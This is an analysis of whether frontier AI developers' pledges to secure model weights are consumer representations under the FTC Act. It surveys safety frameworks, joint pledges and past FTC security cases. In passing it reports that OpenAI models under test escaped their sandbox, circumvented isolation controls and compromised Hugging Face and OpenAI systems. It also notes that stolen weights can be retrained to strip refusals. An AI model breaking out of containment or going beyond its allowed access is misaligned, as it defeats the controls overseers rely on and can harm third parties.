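# Whether frontier AI developers' weight-security pledges are consumer representations under the FTC Act

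## What model weights are and how the FTC defines deception

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. The companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, have said in various settings that they protect their weights from theft. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that deceives consumers. No known court ruling or Commission decision settles whether a false statement about weight security would count as deceiving consumers. Older cases about advertising and broken promises offer analogies, but how well they apply depends largely on who heard the statement and what it might have led them to do.

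### What a thief gets

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds those numbers a great many times, and turns the result back into text. The weights are the multipliers, and they start out more or less random. During training, the developer's software runs huge amounts of text through the model, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. The trained weights hold most of what the developer's spending on chips, data and staff has bought.

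Model weights are ordinary files. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive.

Customers of a closed model never receive the weights. They send requests to the developer's servers and get answers back, and the developer can filter the requests, log them or close the account. (Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, so theft is not a concern for those models.) Someone who copies a closed model's weights escapes these controls, and the developer cannot recall the copy. The thief still needs suitable hardware, which for the largest models means a rack of expensive chips, so a government or a well-funded criminal group could use a stolen frontier model more easily than a lone hacker could. With that hardware, the thief can run the model without the developer's knowledge. Further training, which costs far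 less than the original run, can remove the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The thief can also study the copy for weaknesses that carry over to the developer's live product, or use it as a free starting point for a rival one.

If an accounting firm uses the developer's model to draft letters and someone steals the model's weights, the firm's service still works as before. A thief who took only the weights does not have the firm's prompts, invoices or payment details, which are stored in other systems. The people in danger may never have bought anything from the developer. They could be patients at a hospital that an attacker breaks into with the stolen model's help or, at the extreme, victims of a weapon that the model helped someone design. Theft of a password database, by contrast, harms the customers whose passwords were in it.

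The theft of a model's weights could directly harm some customers. A customer may have paid for a version of the model trained on its own confidential documents, and models can sometimes reproduce pieces of their training text. A business that has built a product on the live model could suffer if the thief uses the copy to work out attacks on it. But most buyers could well suffer no direct harm, which makes weight security an awkward subject for a consumer-protection statute.

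### Section 5 and the three elements of deception

The FTC describes its two primary missions as protecting competition and protecting consumers. Its general consumer-protection power comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce" (quoted in FTC, 2025) but does not define "deceptive".

The FTC (1983) gave a working definition of deception in a letter of 14 October 1983 to Representative John Dingell, whose committee had asked about the agency's enforcement policy. The letter, which lawyers call the Deception Statement, distils principles from decades of decided cases. Two commissioners dissented from it. A policy statement explains how an agency intends to use its power and does not bind courts as a statute would. The FTC's 2025 overview still defines deception by reference to the 1983 letter.

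Under the Deception Statement, the FTC needs a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead. A representation can be express or implied. It can also be a promise, since the FTC lists failure to perform promised services among the practices found deceptive in earlier cases. An omission is deceptive when a company leaves out information that consumers need to avoid being misled by what it does say, although the FTC adds that a company need not disclose everything consumers might find useful. An objective claim also implies that the company has evidence for it, which lawyers call substantiation. A company without that evidence has misled its audience about the basis of the claim, even if the claim later turns out to be true.

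The FTC judges a statement from the position of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. It illustrates an unreasonable reading with an example from a 1963 decision: a few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but a baker in Ohio does not deceive them by selling it. A practice can still be deceptive if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable consumers. If a company aims a statement at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it, so it judges a prescription drug advertisement aimed at doctors in light of what doctors know.

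Finally, the statement must be material, meaning likely to affect a consumer's choice of a product or conduct regarding it. The FTC presumes that some kinds of claim are material, including express claims, but a company can rebut the presumption. The FTC calls injury and materiality "different names for the same concept." In its view, consumers are injured if they would have chosen differently but for the deception. The accounting firm could therefore count as injured even though the theft cost it nothing, if it would have picked another supplier had it known how poorly the developer guarded its weights. If it would have bought the same subscription anyway, it has no injury in this sense, however reckless the developer was.

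The FTC asks whether a practice is likely to mislead, "rather than whether it causes actual deceptions", so it does not have to prove that anyone was deceived. It also does not have to prove intent, because none of the three elements refers to the company's state of mind. A false security claim could therefore be deceptive even if the executive who made it sincerely believed it. Evidence of intent still helps the agency, because the FTC presumes that consumers' reading of a statement is reasonable if the company intended that reading, and infers that an implied claim is material if the company intended to make it.

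The Listerine case, which the FTC cites several times in the Deception Statement, shows all three elements of deception in an ordinary product claim. The mouthwash's label put the phrase "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" directly before a list of uses that included colds and sore throats. In 1975 the Commission found that this placement conveyed a representation that Listerine could prevent or cure colds because it killed germs, which was false. The Commission judged the claim from the position of the "average listener". It gave no credit for pro forma disclaimers that the product could not prevent colds absolutely, because promises of fewer colds immediately followed them. The claim was clearly material because it concerned health and whether the product worked, both of which the FTC treats as important to buyers. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 1977.

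In that case, the person who read the label was usually also the one who bought the bottle and had the cold. With weight security, an official may read a developer's safety framework (its published plan for limiting severe risks), while a business buys the subscription and a third party bears the risk.

### What the FTC can do about a violation

An inquiry into deceptive practices usually starts with civil investigative demands, which the press often calls subpoenas. These can compel a company to produce documents, give testimony and answer written questions, and the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce them. Once it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, the FTC can bring a complaint before an administrative law judge or ask a federal court for an injunction. Many companies prefer to settle through a consent order, in which they admit no liability but accept binding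 terms on their future conduct. A company that breaks a final order can be fined up to $53,088 for each violation, according to eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025), the government's online text of the regulation. *What can you buy for $51,744*, a note for advertisers from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, points out that the FTC normally cannot get civil penalties for a first deception.

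A developer whose weight-security pledge turned out to be false would probably face an order before a fine. The FTC can establish deception without proving the developer's state of mind, but to win redress for consumers after an administrative order, it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. If the Commission rules a practice deceptive after a contested proceeding and issues a final order, it can also seek penalties from other companies that carry on the same practice with actual knowledge that it is unlawful. A settlement with one developer would not expose others to those penalties.

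Section 5 also bans unfair practices, meaning those that cause or are likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Deception depends on what a company led consumers to believe, but unfairness requires no statement, so an unfairness case could proceed against a developer that guarded its weights badly and never mentioned security.

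### The 2026 investigation

The FTC is already investigating the companies most likely to face these questions. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks their technology may pose to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, which dates the start of the inquiry to that summer. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed in July that models under test had escaped their sandbox, a sealed-off testing environment, and compromised some of the AI platform Hugging Face's systems. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) adds that the inquiry extends to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities.

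The formal demands followed on 14 October. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) describes civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI of more than 50 pages each. According to a single unnamed source, they cover security incidents, safeguarding practices, marketing materials and privacy policies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands concern potential consumer protection violations, and that the agency declined to comment further. On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that individuals at other AI companies had also received such demands, and that Anthropic had warned of significant costs and changes to the design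 of its models. As far as press reports show, no complaint or settlement had followed by early December.

That list of documents would fit an inquiry into many kinds of claims, including claims about weight security, because an investigator comparing what a company told its buyers with what happened inside would ask for marketing materials and incident records together. The incidents that made the news that summer involved models breaking out of tests, which is a different failure from an outsider copying the weights. The agency may also be interested in claims that overstate risk. Walker reports that FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson had accused AI firms of trying to panic Americans into supporting rules that would shut out smaller competitors, and someone with that view might look at claims that exaggerate danger as readily as claims that exaggerate protection. The FTC has published no theory of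 liability about weight security, but that is weak evidence either way because its investigations are generally non-public before a complaint.

Two lawsuits against OpenAI give some idea of how lawyers classify these harms. Curi reports that a group of state attorneys general sued on 14 October, alleging that the company had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot, which is a deception claim about the product people were using. Two weeks earlier, a public interest law group sued over the Hugging Face breach and, according to Walker, alleged an unfair business practice that threatened serious harm to the public. A stolen model looks more like the breach, because most of the danger falls on people who aren't the developer's customers. To treat a false weight-security pledge as deception, the FTC would have to connect it to customers.

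A developer's false public promise to keep its weights safe from criminal groups does not by itself violate Section 5. The promise must also have reached people whom the Act protects as consumers, in a form they could reasonably take as fact or commitment, and must have been likely to affect which products they bought or how they used them.

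## What AI developers have said about protecting weights, and to whom

Developers make most of their statements about weight security to governments and in published policy documents that few customers are likely to look for. Their pages for business customers deal mainly with the customer's own data. Some of the developers' statements describe what a company already does, some promise what it will do, and others only name a goal. A description of current practice is true or false when the company publishes it, but a company may not break a promise until years after making it.

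### Joint pledges

The wording that later documents keep repeating dates from July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI gave the White House eight voluntary commitments. In the third, they agreed to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". (An insider threat is an employee or contractor who might steal or leak them.) The companies also agreed to limit access to the weights to staff whose jobs require it. Eight more companies signed in September 2023 and Apple followed in July 2024, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

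The July text covered only models more powerful than any then released, so GPT-4 and Claude 2 fell outside it. In September the White House changed the test to cover models more powerful than the signing company's own best. Today's frontier models would meet either test. The word "unreleased" probably doesn't exclude them, since a company can sell access to a model while keeping its weights private. The signatories said they would follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The government later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues note that this did not undo the companies' commitments.

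This is mostly a promise of effort. A company could invest heavily, restrict access as agreed and still lose its weights to a skilled enough thief.

In May 2024, sixteen companies repeated the phrase about cybersecurity and insider threats almost word for word in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI summit in Seoul. The signatories included xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had not joined the 2023 pledge. Both times, the companies made the promise to governments, which then published it.

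The newest joint pledge appears to leave weights out. On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises its four commitments:

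- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use
- an internal team that checks those controls and sees that the company fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent directors that oversees all of this

Nothing in that summary concerns the theft of weights. The closest point is that companies should make sure their models do not break into other systems. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the accord's phrase "robust internal controls", which a company could read as covering weight security. But a developer that neglected weight security would not clearly have broken the accord. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal duty.

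More specific statements may follow soon. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the six companies have agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. A company that listed weight security in its roadmap would be making a new, dated public statement about it.

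The companies and the administration's AI task force settled those dates at a meeting that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson attended as a vice chair of the task force. The FTC's inquiry into AI companies had become public the day after the accord (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). Ferguson, whose agency polices deception, has therefore been part of the audience for these pledges, though as a government official rather than a customer.

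### How much evidence companies had published by the end of 2024

Wang and colleagues examined whether companies had kept the 2023 commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each of the 16 companies on all of them, using only what the company had published by 31 December 2024. Three of the indicators concern weights. A company earned one point each if its own documents showed that it had cybersecurity practices for its weights, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights.

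The companies averaged 53% across all eight commitments but only 17% on weight security, where 11 of the 16 scored zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Scale AI, Salesforce and Stability AI. Each company could earn three points, so the 17% average represents about eight of 48 possible points, all earned by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

A zero means that the researchers found insufficient public evidence, not that they found a broken promise. The companies had promised to protect their weights but not to publish how, and a company might reasonably keep quiet about its defences because a description would help an attacker. Wang and colleagues also cite weight security as an example of a commitment that doesn't suit every signatory, since some barely develop models of their own.

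The scores are weak evidence of whether anyone deceived the public, because a company can meet the FTC's substantiation rule with evidence it keeps in its own files. The study does show that, at the end of 2024, most signatories had told the public almost nothing about weight security beyond the pledge itself, so outsiders had few specific claims to check.

### Safety frameworks that describe current practice

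OpenAI has since published much of the detail that the researchers were looking for. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices fit emerging legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. In the framework, OpenAI writes about weights in the present tense, saying that it encrypts them in storage and when they move between systems, monitors them continuously and controls who can reach them. The access controls include multi-factor authentication, approval by more than one person, and detailed logs. OpenAI also says that it screens employees and contractors, monitors for unusual activity inside the company, and checks its security through penetration tests (simulated attacks) and outside audits.

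These are statements of fact that an investigator could test by checking, for example, whether a set of weights sat unencrypted on a server, or whether one engineer could have copied them without a second person's approval. OpenAI leaves itself some room by calling the measures "appropriate" and the list non-exhaustive, but it states without qualification that the listed controls exist.

Regulators seem to be the main audience. OpenAI says the document is meant to meet baseline legal requirements, and its security list has headings that closely follow the EU code's. OpenAI also says, more broadly, that it shares what it learns "so that society can make well-informed choices". The security section mentions customers only as owners of data that OpenAI protects along with its weights.

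xAI made a bolder claim in August 2025. In its Risk Management Framework, it said it had put in place security sufficient to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing its critical model information. OpenAI's list describes safeguards without naming an attacker they would defeat, whereas xAI claimed a result. If a criminal gang had copied the weights of xAI's Grok model the following week, the theft alone would have been strong evidence that the claim was false. A theft from OpenAI would prove much less, because encryption and access controls can all be present and still fail.

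### Safety frameworks that promise or recommend

Anthropic's policy has changed the most. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original September 2023 policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless the company had measures, including security measures, to keep the risks acceptable. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and a more dangerous model required a higher level.

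Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, also narrowed one security commitment. Anthropic no longer required its ASL-3 security standard to withstand sophisticated insiders, meaning those who had or could obtain access to the systems that process weights. Later that month it activated ASL-3 for the first time, for its model Claude Opus 4, and announced that the standard involved more than 100 security controls. One limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. Such a limit works because weights are so large. If outgoing traffic could not exceed ten megabytes a second, for example, a thief would need more than two days to copy a two-terabyte model, and the company would have that long to notice.

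Anthropic restructured its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in 2026. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, the company acknowledges that its previous policy committed it to keeping its models' risks at acceptable levels whatever other developers did. It now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It reasons that if a careful developer paused while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

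There is a clear gap between Anthropic's plan and its recommendation for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that developers of such models have security roughly in line with level 4 on a five-level scale from RAND, a research organisation, which should stop most standard operations by the world's leading state hackers. Its own plan is protection at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses. When Anthropic introduced ASL-3, it said the security measures were mainly aimed at sophisticated non-state attackers.

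Anthropic still promises to protect models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. For these models, it says it "will maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, which include "a number of noteworthy security controls". It also expects to keep meeting the recommendation it makes to the industry for such models, which is to take precautions against opportunistic theft of weights, but it says it cannot guarantee that it will meet it against attackers who keep adapting.

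The policy also requires Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for security and other areas. The company says these goals "are not hard commitments" and that it will openly grade its progress on them. Its plans for a model able to automate the work of Anthropic's research teams include "moonshot" research into defences against the world's best-resourced attackers. That commits the company to doing the research, which may not produce a working defence.

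A single Anthropic document contains a promise, an expectation, a set of goals and a recommendation to others, all concerning the same model weights. Anyone quoting it in a complaint would need to check which of these the quoted passage is.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also presents security levels as recommendations. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it matched dangerous capabilities to RAND levels, from level 2 for a model that gives substantial help with cyberattacks to level 4 for one that could automate AI research. In the previous version, from February 2025, the company warned that its adoption of these protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic moved to a similar position a year later.

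In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta said that if a model reached the framework's highest risk level, the company would stop development, restrict access to a small number of experts and protect the model from theft as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". That condition might never be met, and the promise does not apply to the many models whose weights Meta has published.

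Besides the framework it wrote for regulators, OpenAI has a *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025. Under it, the company does not release a model that reaches "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the blog AI Lab Watch, High capability in biology and chemistry, in cyberattacks, or in AI self-improvement triggers security controls. In the first two areas, OpenAI adds other safeguards, such as measures against misuse by customers. For self-improvement, High capability triggers only security controls, so OpenAI's defence there depends on keeping others from obtaining the model's weights.

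The same critique calls OpenAI's accountability on security disappointing. Its author wanted OpenAI to say which attackers it planned to withstand and which it did not, as Anthropic had done. The author also wanted OpenAI to publish information about past incidents, which it had sometimes declined to share. Unless OpenAI names the attackers, it is hard to tell what level of protection it has promised.

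Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting this framework. The company was still applying the existing rules on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* classed its Astra model as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the level above High, and said the model needed stronger safeguards. Anyone who relies on a sentence from one of these frameworks needs to know which version it came from. Anthropic's policy went through five versions between February and July 2026 alone.

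### Statements to Congress and federal agencies

In July 2023, a few days after the White House commitments, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He urged the United States to secure the AI supply chain, which he described as running from chipmaking equipment to the models stored on the servers of "companies like ours". In giving this policy advice, he implied that Anthropic's weights were worth stealing but did not claim that the company already protected them well.

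Anthropic addressed the subject again in March 2025, in a submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was collecting views for a national AI action plan. The company asked for classified channels through which developers and intelligence agencies could share information about threats, faster security clearances for people in the industry, and better security standards for AI infrastructure. These requests are hard to read as a claim that its weights were already safe from every attacker.

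In October 2026, OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* made a broader appeal to governments, calling on them to require developers, and the businesses that run or use their models, to secure the systems they control. The paper was not a response to a consultation, but its intended readers are again officials.

OpenAI wrote in its May governance framework that "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default" (egress is data leaving the sandbox). In the October paper, OpenAI also said of the Hugging Face breach that its models had "circumvented controls intended to isolate them" during tests and had compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The May sentence may still have been true, because the tests ran with reduced safeguards, "by default" allows for exceptions, and models can be sandboxed even if the sandbox fails to contain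 them. The paper did not describe a theft of weights. But the two documents show how an investigator might compare a statement made in one channel with an admission made in another.

### What business customers read

A company choosing an AI supplier is likely to start with the supplier's security and privacy pages. On its enterprise privacy page in 2025, OpenAI told business customers that it encrypted their data in storage and in transit and did not train its models on that data by default. It also cited a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside accounting firm examines how a service provider protects the information it handles. These are statements of present fact or policy made directly to buyers, but they concern the customer's data.

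OpenAI makes parts of the same claim in its governance framework, the document for regulators. The framework describes a single security programme that protects "model weights, training data, and customer data", and cites as evidence SOC 2 audits and certification under ISO 27001, an international security standard. A buyer who relies on the SOC 2 audit is therefore relying on a programme that OpenAI has told regulators also protects the weights.

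The link between a developer's SOC 2 audit and its pledge to protect weights is weaker than it looks. A buyer may never have seen the governance framework that contains the pledge. The company can also choose which of its systems the audit covers, so an auditor could approve its handling of customer data without examining the weights. A sales page that named weights and cited the audit as proof of their protection would make the link much more direct.

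Prospectuses discuss weight theft too, but as a risk to people buying shares.

### Channels and audiences

Developers seldom say whom a document is for, so the likely audience depends on who received it and why the company wrote it.

| Channel | Example | What the company says about security | Kind of statement | Apparent audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint pledge | White House commitments, 2023; Seoul commitments, 2024 | Signatories will invest in protecting unreleased weights | Promise | Governments, then the public |
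| Joint pledge | White House accord, September 2026 | Controls, audits and board oversight; no weight commitment in Mascellino's summary | Promise | The White House, then the public |
| Safety framework | OpenAI's governance framework, May 2026 | Encryption, monitoring and access controls protect the weights | Present fact | Regulators in California and the EU; the public |
| Safety framework | xAI's Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Security is sufficient to stop a motivated non-state thief | Present fact | Policymakers and the public |
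| Safety framework | Anthropic's scaling policy, July 2026 | The company will maintain ASL-3 protections; RAND level 4 for more dangerous models across the industry | Promise; recommendation | Policymakers, other developers and the public |
| Safety framework | Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025 | A RAND level for each dangerous capability | Recommendation | Policymakers, other developers and the public |
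| Safety framework | Meta's framework, February 2025 | Protection from theft, as far as practicable, at the highest risk level | Conditional promise | Policymakers and the public |
| Testimony | Amodei to a Senate subcommittee, July 2023 | The country should secure models on developers' servers | Policy advice | Senators |
| Consultation | Anthropic's action plan submission, March 2025 | Government should help developers improve security | Request | Federal officials |
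| Policy paper | OpenAI's governance proposals, October 2026 | Governments should require developers to secure their systems | Policy advice | Governments |
| Customer page | OpenAI's enterprise privacy page, 2025 | Encryption and audits protect customer data | Present fact | Business customers |
| Prospectus | Anthropic's prospectus | Weight theft is a business risk | Risk disclosure | Investors |

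## Which promises the FTC has enforced before

For more than twenty years, the FTC has charged companies with making deceptive security promises. The promises appeared in advertisements and privacy policies, and sometimes in places that look less like marketing, such as a product-support page or an interview in a trade magazine. The companies aimed almost all of these promises at people who used the product or might buy it.

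Most of these companies settled without admitting liability, so the complaints show what the FTC is willing to charge, which may be more than a court would uphold. One, the router maker D-Link, contested its case long enough for a judge to rule on which charges could go ahead.

### Security promises to customers

An early example is the FTC's *In the Matter of Microsoft Corporation* (2002), a complaint about Passport, which let people sign in to many websites with one account. Microsoft told users in a Q&A, on the Passport home page and in its privacy policy that it protected their information with, for example, "powerful online security technology". The FTC read these statements together as a claim that Microsoft used reasonable and appropriate measures to protect personal information. It alleged that the claim was false because Microsoft lacked adequate procedures for preventing and detecting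 unauthorised access, looking for vulnerabilities, and keeping the records needed for a security audit, but it did not allege that anyone had broken in.

In effect, the FTC read a vague promise of good security as a promise of reasonable security, then compared that promise with what Microsoft had done. It used nearly the same formula against Twitter in 2011 and GoDaddy in 2025.

The Microsoft complaint also covered Passport Wallet, which stored card details for online shopping. Microsoft had advertised that the wallet made purchases safer, but the FTC alleged that most customers' purchases were just as secure without it. Under this charge, the claim could be deceptive even if Microsoft's security was good, as long as the wallet made purchases no safer. A developer that told buyers it protected its weights better than its rivals did would be making the same kind of comparative claim.

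Microsoft settled. The order required regular independent third-party reviews of Passport's security programme, according to eWeek's *Feds Chide Microsofts Passport*. The article also quotes Timothy Muris, then the FTC's chairman, on the need for companies to keep their security promises.

A specific technical claim is easier to disprove than a general one. Henry Schein Practice Solutions advertised that Dentrix G5, its software for dentists, encrypted patient records. The FTC's 2016 complaint *In the Matter of Henry Schein Practice Solutions, Inc* alleges that the database supplier told Schein in November 2010 that the supplier's method was weaker than standard encryption and had never been publicly tested. Schein launched the product in 2012 anyway. In June 2013 a federal cybersecurity team described the method as a "weak obfuscation algorithm", and the supplier agreed to rename it "Data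 Camouflage". Schein kept advertising encryption for another seven months.

Schein made these claims in a brochure, newsletters, its own magazine and an interview with *DentalTown Magazine*. Again, the FTC alleged no breach. It said that dentists who knew the truth might have bought another product or added other protections. They might also have responded differently to a breach, because federal health rules excuse dentists from telling patients about lost data if it was properly encrypted. The FTC settled the case for $250,000.

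In the Schein case, the buyers were dentists but the people most at risk were their patients, just as the people most at risk from stolen model weights may not be the developer's customers. The case also concerned the word "encryption", which has a meaning engineers can check. OpenAI states in its governance framework that it encrypts its weights. If a developer made that claim but used a weak substitute, the claim would be false even if nobody stole the weights. But the dentists had legal duties to their patients that depended on the encryption being real, while a business that subscribes to an AI model normally has no legal duty to anyone to keep the model's weights secret.

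D-Link's case involved a document that looks more like a safety framework than an advertisement. The company sold home routers and internet-connected cameras. According to the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission v. D-Link Corporation et al* (2017), its American subsidiary posted a "Security Event Response Policy" on its support page in December 2013, after well-publicised flaws in its products, and kept it there until September 2015. D-Link stated in the policy that it prohibited any intentional feature that allowed unauthorised access, such as a hidden account or a backdoor. The FTC read this as a broader claim than the wording, that D-Link took reasonable steps to secure its products. It alleged that D-Link had left in easily preventable flaws, including a camera login with "guest" as both username and password. The FTC announced that its commissioners had approved the lawsuit by two votes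 to one.

In September 2017, Judge James Donato of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in *Federal Trade Commission v. D-Link Systems, Inc.* He held the FTC to the stricter pleading standard for fraud, which requires a complaint to specify what the company said, when, and why it was false. Three of the five deception charges met that standard, those concerning the support-page policy, the router brochures and the cameras' set-up screens.

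Donato dismissed the other two charges, though the FTC could amend and refile them. One concerned advertising for the cameras, including a brochure with the word "SECURITY" across the bottom of each page. Donato reasoned that the product was a home security camera, so a sensible customer would not take the word as a claim about hackers. The other concerned statements on the routers' set-up screens, and it failed because the FTC had not dated them. Dates would matter at least as much for a developer that revises its safety framework several times a year.

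D-Link made two other arguments that a developer might well make too. It argued that the FTC had not identified any consumers who relied on the policy, and it pointed to a line at the end that left readers to judge whether the information suited them. Donato rejected both arguments because the FTC did not have to plead reliance by particular consumers, and a disclaimer does not automatically excuse a deceptive statement. In his view, this disclaimer tried to make consumers bear the risk that D-Link was "wrong, reckless or outright lying".

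Donato also dismissed a separate unfairness charge because the FTC had not identified any customer whose data or device an attacker had reached. The deception charges survived without any such incident. Donato added that the unfairness charge might have been stronger if the FTC had tied it to D-Link's advertising, because buying a device that is less secure than advertised could amount to a substantial injury, especially when many people do it. That remark would help the FTC in a case about weights, where customers might have paid for security they did not get but suffered no other loss. However, it was an aside, and it concerned the security of a device that customers took home.

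*FTC v. D-Link Systems* ended in a settlement without a finding of liability, according to Cause of Action Institute, which represented D-Link (*Settlement in Federal Trade Commission v. D-Link Systems Includes No Finding*).

The FTC charged GoDaddy, which hosts websites for about five million customers, over false promises and breaches. *In the Matter of GoDaddy Inc* lists claims the company made on its hosting page, in marketing emails, in a Facebook advertisement and in its "Trust Center", a set of web pages about security and privacy. GoDaddy advertised an "award-winning" security team that watched customers' sites around the clock. According to the complaint, as of September 2020 the company's main tracking tool covered only about 15,000 of the roughly 450,000 devices it eventually identified. GoDaddy did not require multi-factor authentication for staff with administrative access until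 after a breach discovered in spring 2020. Attackers got in repeatedly between 2019 and 2022, and in 2021 one of them requested data on 1.2 million customers.

The breaches illustrated GoDaddy's security failures, but the false claim was still about its practices. The FTC devoted pages of the complaint to missing logs, unpatched servers and weak monitoring, much as it had listed Microsoft's missing procedures in a case without a breach. The FTC finalized the GoDaddy order in 2025, and the complaint names Andrew Ferguson as chairman, so the agency's present leadership has supported this kind of case.

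Twitter and Zoom settled similar charges. According to the FTC, the charges against Twitter concerned its privacy policy. *In the Matter of Zoom Video Communications, Inc* concerned Zoom's claims that meetings were end-to-end encrypted, meaning that only the participants could decode them.

| Case | Where the promise appeared | Main audience | What it protected | Did the FTC allege a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
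| Microsoft Passport, 2002 | Q&A, home page, privacy policy | Users | Users' personal and payment information | No |
| Twitter, 2011 | Privacy policy, help pages | Users | Non-public user information and private messages | Yes, two intrusions |
| Henry Schein, 2016 | Brochure, newsletters, company magazine, trade-magazine interview | Dentists | Patients' records | No |
| D-Link, 2017 | Support-page policy, brochures, packaging, set-up screens | Buyers of routers and cameras | Customers' devices and home networks | It cited press reports of compromised devices but no individual victim |
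| Zoom, 2020 | App, website, security guides, white paper, blog posts, replies to customers | Users and business buyers | The content of meetings | Not for the encryption claims |
| GoDaddy, 2025 | Hosting page, emails, Trust Center, Facebook advertisement | Mostly small businesses | Customers' websites and data | Yes, several |

The FTC treated statements in Zoom's technical white paper and its direct replies to customers' questions as representations, along with those on its website. Large companies often send a supplier a security questionnaire before they sign a contract. If a developer falsely answered in one that its weights were encrypted, it would be making the same sort of statement as Zoom did, though few outsiders would see it.

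### Pledges made under outside programmes

Developers made their best-known weight-security pledges to governments, at the White House and in Seoul. The FTC cases closest in form are those over pledges that companies first made to an outside body.

Many of them involve Privacy Shield, a voluntary programme that the US Commerce Department negotiated with the European Commission so that American companies could receive personal data from the EU. In the GoDaddy case, the pledge became a consumer representation in these steps:

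1. GoDaddy certified to the Commerce Department in January 2017 that it followed the programme's principles, and it renewed the certification every year. One principle required "reasonable and appropriate measures" to protect personal information.
2. Under the programme's terms, a company was free to stay out, but once it joined it had to comply. The terms also warned that the FTC could enforce the pledge under Section 5.
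3. GoDaddy repeated the pledge to its users. By March 2018 its privacy policy included a statement that it took part in Privacy Shield and had certified its compliance.
4. The FTC treated this as a representation to consumers that GoDaddy followed all the principles, including the one on security.
5. The FTC compared the security principle with GoDaddy's actual practices and alleged that the representation was false.

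The third step turned a filing with a government department into something GoDaddy told its customers. Because of that step, the claim still mattered after companies could no longer rely on Privacy Shield for transfers. Europe's highest court had ruled in July 2020 that the programme did not protect Europeans' data adequately, but the FTC answered that GoDaddy had still told consumers it would comply. By the same reasoning, a developer that kept advertising its White House commitments could not defend a false claim by pointing out that the administration that collected them had left office.

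The FTC has also acted against companies that falsely claimed to belong to a programme. In January 2014 it announced settlements with twelve companies that had claimed to be currently certified under Safe Harbor, the US–EU arrangement that preceded Privacy Shield, although their certifications had lapsed. The FTC did not have to show that any of them had mishandled data. A developer that falsely told customers it had signed the Seoul commitments would be making a similar claim, and an investigator could check it against the list of signatories without examining the developer's security.

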